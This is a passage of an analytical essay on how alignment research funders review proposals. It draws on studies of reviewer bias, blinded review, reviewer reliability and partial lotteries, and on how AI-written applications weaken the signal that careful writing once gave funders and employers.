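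The finding about novelty is less certain, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It relies on 689 scores, or about 50 proposals' worth, and on adjustments for each proposal's keywords, its author's publications and its layout. Before adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was almost zero. The team also could not rule out that the most novel ideas were worse on average.

For an outsider to alignment, one of these effects would raise a proposal's score and the other would lower it. If a physicist proposes a project to alignment researchers who know little physics, they may miss problems that another physicist would spot, and score it generously. But a proposal that combines physics with alignment is also novel, which would lower its score. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, because its reviewers were all accomplished medical researchers and none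 had to judge a subject as far from their own as physics.

A funder that compares raw scores will favour whichever proposals happened to go to non-specialists. When the team ranked proposals using only the scores of the reviewers closest to the subject, the average proposal moved 32 places. Shuffling 150 proposals at random would move the average one 50 places. Some of the movement came from relying on fewer reviewers, but a funder could still correct for how harsh each reviewer is and how close they are to the subject.

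Closeness may help applicants when reviewers can see their names. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with a study of NIH committees by the economist Danielle Li, which found that applicants who cited a committee's members were more likely to win funding. The committees' decisions on those applicants also matched the later quality of the research more closely. The committees seem to have favoured applicants they knew and also had better information about them, so unfamiliar applicants were at a disadvantage for both reasons.

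### Choice of words at the Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges programme asked for short proposals and hid applicants' names from reviewers. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examined 6,794 proposals submitted by US life scientists between 2008 and 2017. Women received lower scores than men, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after adjusting for topic, applicants' publications and earlier applications, and reviewers' characteristics.

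Most of the gap came from how applicants described their research. Women used more words specific to one topic and fewer words common to many topics, and reviewers preferred the broader wording. When the economists adjusted for wording, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The economists call the gap "fully mediated" by the text, which is a little strong, since nearly half of it could remain.

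Word choice partly reflects the project itself, because someone with a narrower project will use narrower words. But women's wording differed from men's even within finely divided topics, and the words that reviewers liked did not predict better research afterwards. If anything, applicants who used broad words later did slightly worse.

To estimate what the grants achieved, Kolev and colleagues compared how applicants' output changed after the decision:

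*effect of funding = (funded applicants' output after − before) − (rejected applicants' output after − before)*

The effect was larger for women. Rejected women later did worse than rejected men on measures such as publications and NIH grants, while funded women did at least as well as funded men and won more NIH funding. This suggests the foundation would have gained by funding more women, but only if funded and rejected applicants would have changed in the same way without the money. This may not hold, because reviewers may have picked people whose careers were already improving, and women who won despite the lower scores may have been unusually strong.

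Outsiders to alignment could have the same trouble with words. A statistician may write about "tail probabilities" where an alignment researcher would write about "rare catastrophic failures". A judge at the AI Alignment Awards translated one such entry, but a reviewer with many applications and a short deadline may not. A funder could ask every applicant what people would be able to do if the project worked, so that applicants don't have to guess that reviewers like broad claims.

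### Removing names at the NIH

InnoCentive could easily hide its entrants' names because its judges needed only a solution. But a grant application contains many clues to its author's identity, including past papers, laboratories and collaborators. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when a funder removes these clues.

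The study used 400 real NIH applications led by Black scientists and 800 led by white scientists. The team chose half of the white scientists' applications to match the Black scientists' on earlier scores, career stage and other characteristics, and picked the other half at random. Six new reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Three read the original, and three read a version with identifying details removed.

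| Average score | Original | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White applicants, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White applicants, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing names roughly halved the gap, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. The evidence for this effect is mixed. In the main test, which the team specified in advance, chance alone would produce a change this large about 17% of the time. A second test, with the randomly chosen applications, gave a clearer result.

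Nakamura and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reviewers may have been giving well-known scientists and universities higher scores because of their reputations, in which case hiding names makes review fairer. Or the applications may have made less sense without the names. A leading expert in a technique might not explain it, expecting reviewers to recognize their name. If so, applicants would soon learn to write differently and the gap would return.

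Reputation seems to matter for institutions too. Applications from the fifth of institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse than others, a bigger difference than the one between Black and white applicants. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant came from one of these institutions gave scores about 0.45 points worse, even after adjusting for the applicant's actual institution and how well they wrote. But reviewers guessed after scoring, so some may have assumed an applicant came from an obscure institution because they disliked the proposal.

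Staff spent between four and 12 hours removing and checking the identifying details in each application. The NIH receives about 55,000 applications a year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*), so redacting them all would take at least 220,000 hours. An alignment funder with a 500-word form could instead ask applicants to leave their names out.

### How far reviewers agree

Even unbiased reviewers may disagree with each other. In a mock NIH review published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 scientists score 25 real applications and found no agreement about which were better. Some people took this as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

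Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed why that goes too far. They measured agreement by its **reliability**:

*reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)*

Here τ² is how much proposals really differ, σ² is how much reviewers differ over the same proposal, and *n* is the number of reviewers. The value ranges from 0, where the scores carry no information about the proposals, to 1, where a new set of reviewers would give the same average scores. All 25 applications in Pier's study had won funding, so they were all good and τ² was small. The study therefore couldn't show much about how well reviewers distinguish proposals that differ more in quality.

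Across 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When Erosheva and colleagues looked only at the best two-thirds, it fell to zero. Reviewers can therefore weed out weak proposals but struggle to rank the rest. Similarly, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, in another set of applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones.

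*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) also found low agreement between reviewers, in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good agreement. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' consistent habits, which suggests that replacing or training the worst reviewers would not help much.

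Discussion makes reviewers on a panel agree more, but not necessarily on the right answer. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) compared several panels that discussed the same applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within panels rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, but agreement between panels was still about zero. An applicant's chances can therefore depend on who the reviewers are, which is one reason the Pioneer Award's change of reviewers may have mattered so much.

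### What a track record adds

The best argument for showing reviewers applicants' names is that past work helps predict future work. Max Harms found applicants' records more informative than their proposals when he chose grants for the Corrigibility Research Fund. But names seem to add little at conferences. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a study that followed conference submissions for five years and found that scores from reviewers who could not see the names predicted citations and publication as well as scores from those who could.

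*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study in which every submission to another conference received both kinds of review, also found that the two kinds predicted publication about equally well. It concluded that hiding names is "not a cure-all", but that showing them adds too little accuracy to justify the risk of favouritism. In the working-paper version, the two systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, so for many applicants the choice of reviewers mattered more than any bias.

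Conference reviewers judge research that somebody has already done. A grant reviewer also has to predict whether the applicant can do it, and a record should help more with that. A funder with no prejudice at all might combine the score with what it knows about similar applicants:

*estimated quality = r × score + (1 − r) × average for similar applicants*

Here *r* is the reliability of the score. Suppose proposals from people the funder knows are worth 6 points on average and proposals from strangers are worth 5. These averages are invented, but the reliabilities follow from the NIH figures.

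| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability | Extra points a stranger needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The less a funder can trust its reviewers' scores, the more it will rely on reputation. Adding reviewers makes the scores more reliable, so it helps unknown applicants even if reviewers can see who they are. A funder that wants to find overlooked people also has a reason to give track records less weight than this formula does, because a strong record makes it more likely that someone else would have paid for the work.

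Removing names works less well in small fields, because reviewers recognise people anyway. In the NIH experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews with the names removed. They recognised 27% of the randomly chosen white applicants, who were more often established scientists, and 19% of the Black applicants. Reviewers would probably recognise more people in alignment, where many researchers post their ideas on the same forum. Blinding would then hide newcomers better than famous people, who would keep some of their advantage.

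But imperfect blinding may still be better than none. A funder could judge ideas without seeing names, then check shortlisted applicants' records to see whether they can carry out their plans. Nakamura and colleagues thought two-stage designs like this were worth exploring. Such a design would help most on the Alignment Project's first form, where most of its rejections happened.

### Drawing lots near the line

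If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder can choose among them at random. In a **partial lottery**, reviewers first remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. Some funders also accept the best proposals outright and draw only among those near the cutoff. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to use a partial lottery, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 article. Other large funders, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had considered the idea without adopting it, and critics worry that it could weaken public trust.

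Choosing by lottery loses little information when scores are close. Suppose the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61, and that scores and true quality both follow bell curves. If two proposals' averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the higher-scoring one is better only about 54% of the time. If they are a full standard deviation apart, it is better about 81% of the time, so a lottery would discard useful information. Pier and her co-authors recommended removing weaker proposals and then holding a lottery, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Their experiment covered only good applications, so it supports this recommendation better than it supports the claim that all review is arbitrary.

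Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried a partial lottery in a programme for unconventional research that ran from 2013 to 2021. A jury chose some of the eligible proposals, and others were drawn at random. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, published in October 2026, reports that the two groups did equally well on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. The jury did not obviously choose better than chance, although these measures are crude and could miss a rare breakthrough in either group. The programme also funded more women and early-career researchers.

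Another German funder, which supports new ideas in university teaching, held its draw before any review. In 2024 it received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this process cost 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone willing to write one. Women made up 47% of the winners, compared with 38% in 2022.

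The lottery may not have caused that rise. In 2022 the funder had considered applications in the order they arrived, which favours people who are free to write one immediately. Ending that practice could have helped women even without a lottery. The statistical evidence is also weak, since the margin of error for the rise extends from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points.

Drawing lots before review would be a poor way to find overlooked researchers. Applicants had less than a one in 11 chance of a review, however good their ideas. Even the outlines took about 11 hours each, counting collaborators' time, so the 6,033 outlines took roughly twice as many hours in total as the full proposals. Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred this system to ordinary review. Most liked the reduced workload, but only 35% thought it fairer.

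A lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff would suit an alignment funder better, but it can only help people whose proposals score well enough to enter. If reviewers penalise novel ideas, many novel proposals will score too low. Also admitting any proposal that one reviewer loved might not rescue many of them, because the Harvard reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. A lower bar for entering the lottery would let in more unusual ideas, but also more weak ones.

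The Alignment Project, which shortlisted 101 of its 800 applicants, could have picked 80 as usual and drawn the other 21 at random from the next 100. Each of those 100 would have had about a one in five chance of four weeks with a research sponsor. Because only luck would have separated the 21 from the other 79, the funder could have followed both groups for a few years to measure what the extra help and money achieved. The Air Force study relied instead on comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff.

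## What happens when applications cost almost nothing to write

A lottery near the funding line works only if reviewers can first remove the weak proposals. That gets harder when an AI model can make a weak proposal read like a strong one. Open calls and essay prizes are the most exposed to this problem, because their reviewers often have only a stranger's writing to judge.

A careful proposal used to tell a funder something even before anyone judged the idea in it. It took time to write, and it took less time for someone who understood the subject. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory behind this, called **signalling**, in 1973. Writing separates strong applicants from weak ones when:

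*cost to a strong applicant < expected gain from writing well < cost to a weak applicant*

Suppose a careful proposal raises an applicant's chance of winning a $10,000 grant by five percentage points, which makes the proposal worth $500 on average. A strong applicant can write one in a day, and she values that day at $300. A weak applicant would need a week of reading first, at a cost of $1,500, so he doesn't write one. If an AI model cuts the cost to $20 for both, both send careful proposals, and the funder can no longer tell the applicants apart by how careful their proposals are.

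### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small digital jobs. Workers bid a price and write a short proposal, usually under 100 words. The two economists obtained the site's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

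To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give it 0, 1 or 2 marks on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and avoided boilerplate. The other four were about skills, experience, English and tone. The total was:

*score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks)*

The highest possible score was 18. A proposal got no marks for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

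| Observed on the site | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 points | none |

"Better" here means scoring one standard deviation higher. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs at nearly four times the average rate. By 2024, employers reasonably gave the score much less weight, because it no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The later sample is smaller, but even the top of its margin of error is less than a third of the earlier figure.

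The time workers spent on an application still predicted a five-star result about as well as before, but employers could no longer judge that time from the text. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that workers had spent longer on scored slightly lower.

Employers also had more applications to read, with the average job drawing 29 before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that when about 60 applications arrive within minutes, any information beyond an applicant's price is valuable. By 2024 employers were getting more of that information from applicants' reputations, which newcomers don't have.

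### What the economists simulated

The records show which workers employers hired, but not how able those workers were. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' prices and the time they spent applying, using a model fitted to the data from before ChatGPT. They then removed written proposals from the model and left everything else unchanged. In this simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

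The direction of that result follows largely from the model's assumption that more capable workers find it easier to write good proposals. The size of the result is more informative, but it is probably an upper estimate for 2024, when employers still gave proposals some weight. The simulation also doesn't include any new way for employers to screen workers.

Part of the loss came from competition on price. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so employers who could no longer recognise them hired cheaper, weaker workers. A funder that pays everyone the same stipend would avoid this part of the loss. But it would also not get the 5% fall in average pay that left the simulated employers no worse off overall.

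Hiring changed mostly within groups that employers could tell apart, such as newcomers and workers with long records, as less able workers took jobs from more able ones. An alignment funder in the same position would support as many unknown people as before, but less able ones. The growing value of reputation in the real data suggests that it might also support fewer of them.

Research proposals should remain more informative than these cover letters, which took workers about a minute and a half on average, because a reviewer can judge the idea in a proposal regardless of who wrote the text. But a 500-word first form like the Alignment Project's leaves less room to explain an idea, and AI models can now suggest the idea too.

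### People whom AI help lets in

AI writing tools also help applicants who would otherwise be at a disadvantage. A mathematician in São Paulo may write poor English, and a self-taught engineer has no university grant office to turn rough notes into a proposal. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website and found that access to the AI tool made cover letters fit the job better and raised workers' chances of hearing back. Workers who had written badly before improved the most.

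Some of that gain may disappear as more people use the tools. Only a minority of the applications Cui and colleagues studied were written with the site's tool, so its users had an advantage over other applicants. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but this did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. That would again favour fluent writers, if recruiters can tell which letters were written without AI.

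The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can make applicants either harder or easier to tell apart, depending on conditions. A strong researcher's proposal might score 8 without AI, and a weak researcher's 5. If AI adds one point to the first and four to the second, both score 9. But the strong researcher may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If AI adds three points to her proposal and one to the weak researcher's, the gap grows from three points to five.

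The result of an open call depends on what happens after people submit the first form. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them could do strong work.

| Invented figures | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants with a convincing form | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other applicants with a convincing form | 135 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| All convincing forms | 195 | 810 |
| Share from able applicants | 31% | 11% |
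| Hours to interview them all for 20 minutes | 65 | 270 |

AI help raises the number of able people who get past the first form from 60 to 90. A funder that can spend 270 hours on interviews will meet all 90. If it has only 65 hours and picks 195 of the convincing forms at random, it will meet about 22 able people, down from 60 before AI help. Whether AI help makes overlooked researchers easier or harder to find therefore depends on how much checking the funder can do.

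### Limits at the NIH and arXiv

Since September 2025, the NIH (2025) has accepted only six applications a year from each lead scientist. It had evidence that AI tools had allowed some to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. The agency also uses detection software to look for applications that AI has substantially written, and rejects them, though it permits limited help. A scientist who relies on AI to correct her English has to guess how much help is allowed.

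Applications to NIH kept rising. According to the agency's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), reviewers handled a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026. By September, the agency had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before most small-business applications were due. In most meetings, committees would discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half, although three reviewers would still comment on every one.

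The NIH does not attribute this increase to AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of new grants fell in both 2025 and 2026, which would give rejected scientists more reason to try again. The NIH had also expected its limit to affect relatively few people. A limit of six prevents anyone from sending 40 applications, but the total can still rise if thousands of people each send one more.

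arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, set its own limit on 1 October 2026. Each person may submit two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation, which depends on volunteers. September's papers had also produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

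| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, first month of the limit | 42,152 |

The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was another record. But October has one more day than September, so papers per day rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed growth a little, but one month of data is too little to tell.

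The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large teams to take turns submitting. Someone working alone can't do that. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). A newcomer whose first submission breaks an unfamiliar rule has therefore used half her monthly allowance. Avasthi also objects that the pace of publishing now depends on how much time moderators have instead of how much science people do.

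Still, most newcomers don't have three papers to post in a month, so the growing number of papers threatens them more than the limit does. Max Harms looks for prizewinners partly on arXiv, where an unknown author now competes for his attention with twice as many papers as two years ago.

Alignment programmes would be getting more applications even without AI writing tools, because the field is growing, so their totals are weak evidence of this problem. Similarity between proposals may be better evidence. Many applicants to Harms's fund suggested much the same tests of chatbots, perhaps because they had asked the same few AI models for ideas. But beginners might also think of these tests themselves, because testing a chatbot is one of the cheapest projects they could do.

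### Who pays for a better test

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers use tests that applicants can't game with AI, or hire people for short trials and judge them by their work. Either would take more time or money than reading a letter did.

| Remedy | Who bears most of the cost | Who may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work sample | Applicants | People with little free time |
| Short live interview | Funder's staff | People who speak English less well than they write it |
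| Paid trial task | Funder's budget | People whose employers forbid outside work |
| Limit per person | Frequent applicants | Few newcomers |
| Entry fee | Applicants | People with little money |
| Referral | People without contacts | Most overlooked researchers |

Limiting the number of applications per person would do little for an alignment fund, where most people probably apply once. A fee would reduce applications, but it costs a weak applicant no more than a strong one, so it fails Spence's test. A refundable fee does better. If the funder charges $50 and refunds everyone whose proposal is good enough to discuss, an applicant with a 90% chance of reaching that standard expects to lose $5, and one with a 20% chance expects to lose $40. But an able researcher who wrongly puts her chances at 20% also expects to lose $40, so the fee could deter the sort of person an open call is supposed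 to reach.

Work samples have the same weakness as letters if nobody sees how the applicant made them. For example, AI agents ran many of the experiments in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Asking for existing work at least takes applicants no extra time, though it favours people who have had the chance to produce some.

An interview can check whether applicants understand what they sent. The interviewer might ask why they rejected an obvious alternative, or which result would make them abandon the project. Anyone who had pasted in a model's proposal without thinking about it would struggle, unless an AI fed them answers during the call. But the interviewer sees and hears the applicant, so the review is no longer blind. Asking everyone the same questions, and having a second person mark a transcript with the name removed, would restore some of the benefit of blind review.

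A paid trial gives better evidence but costs more. Forty people doing a ten-hour task at $50 an hour would cost $20,000, less than one typical grant from the Future Fund's regrantors. An engineer with a full-time job could fit ten hours into two weekends, but couldn't do a month-long full-time trial. Applicants would use AI on the task, but that matters less in a trial because they would also use it in the funded research.

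Relying on referrals is the easiest way for a funder to cope with too many applications, but it in effect turns an open call back into an invitation. A funder could give interviews to people with referrals, as long as it keeps enough interviews for applicants nobody has recommended.
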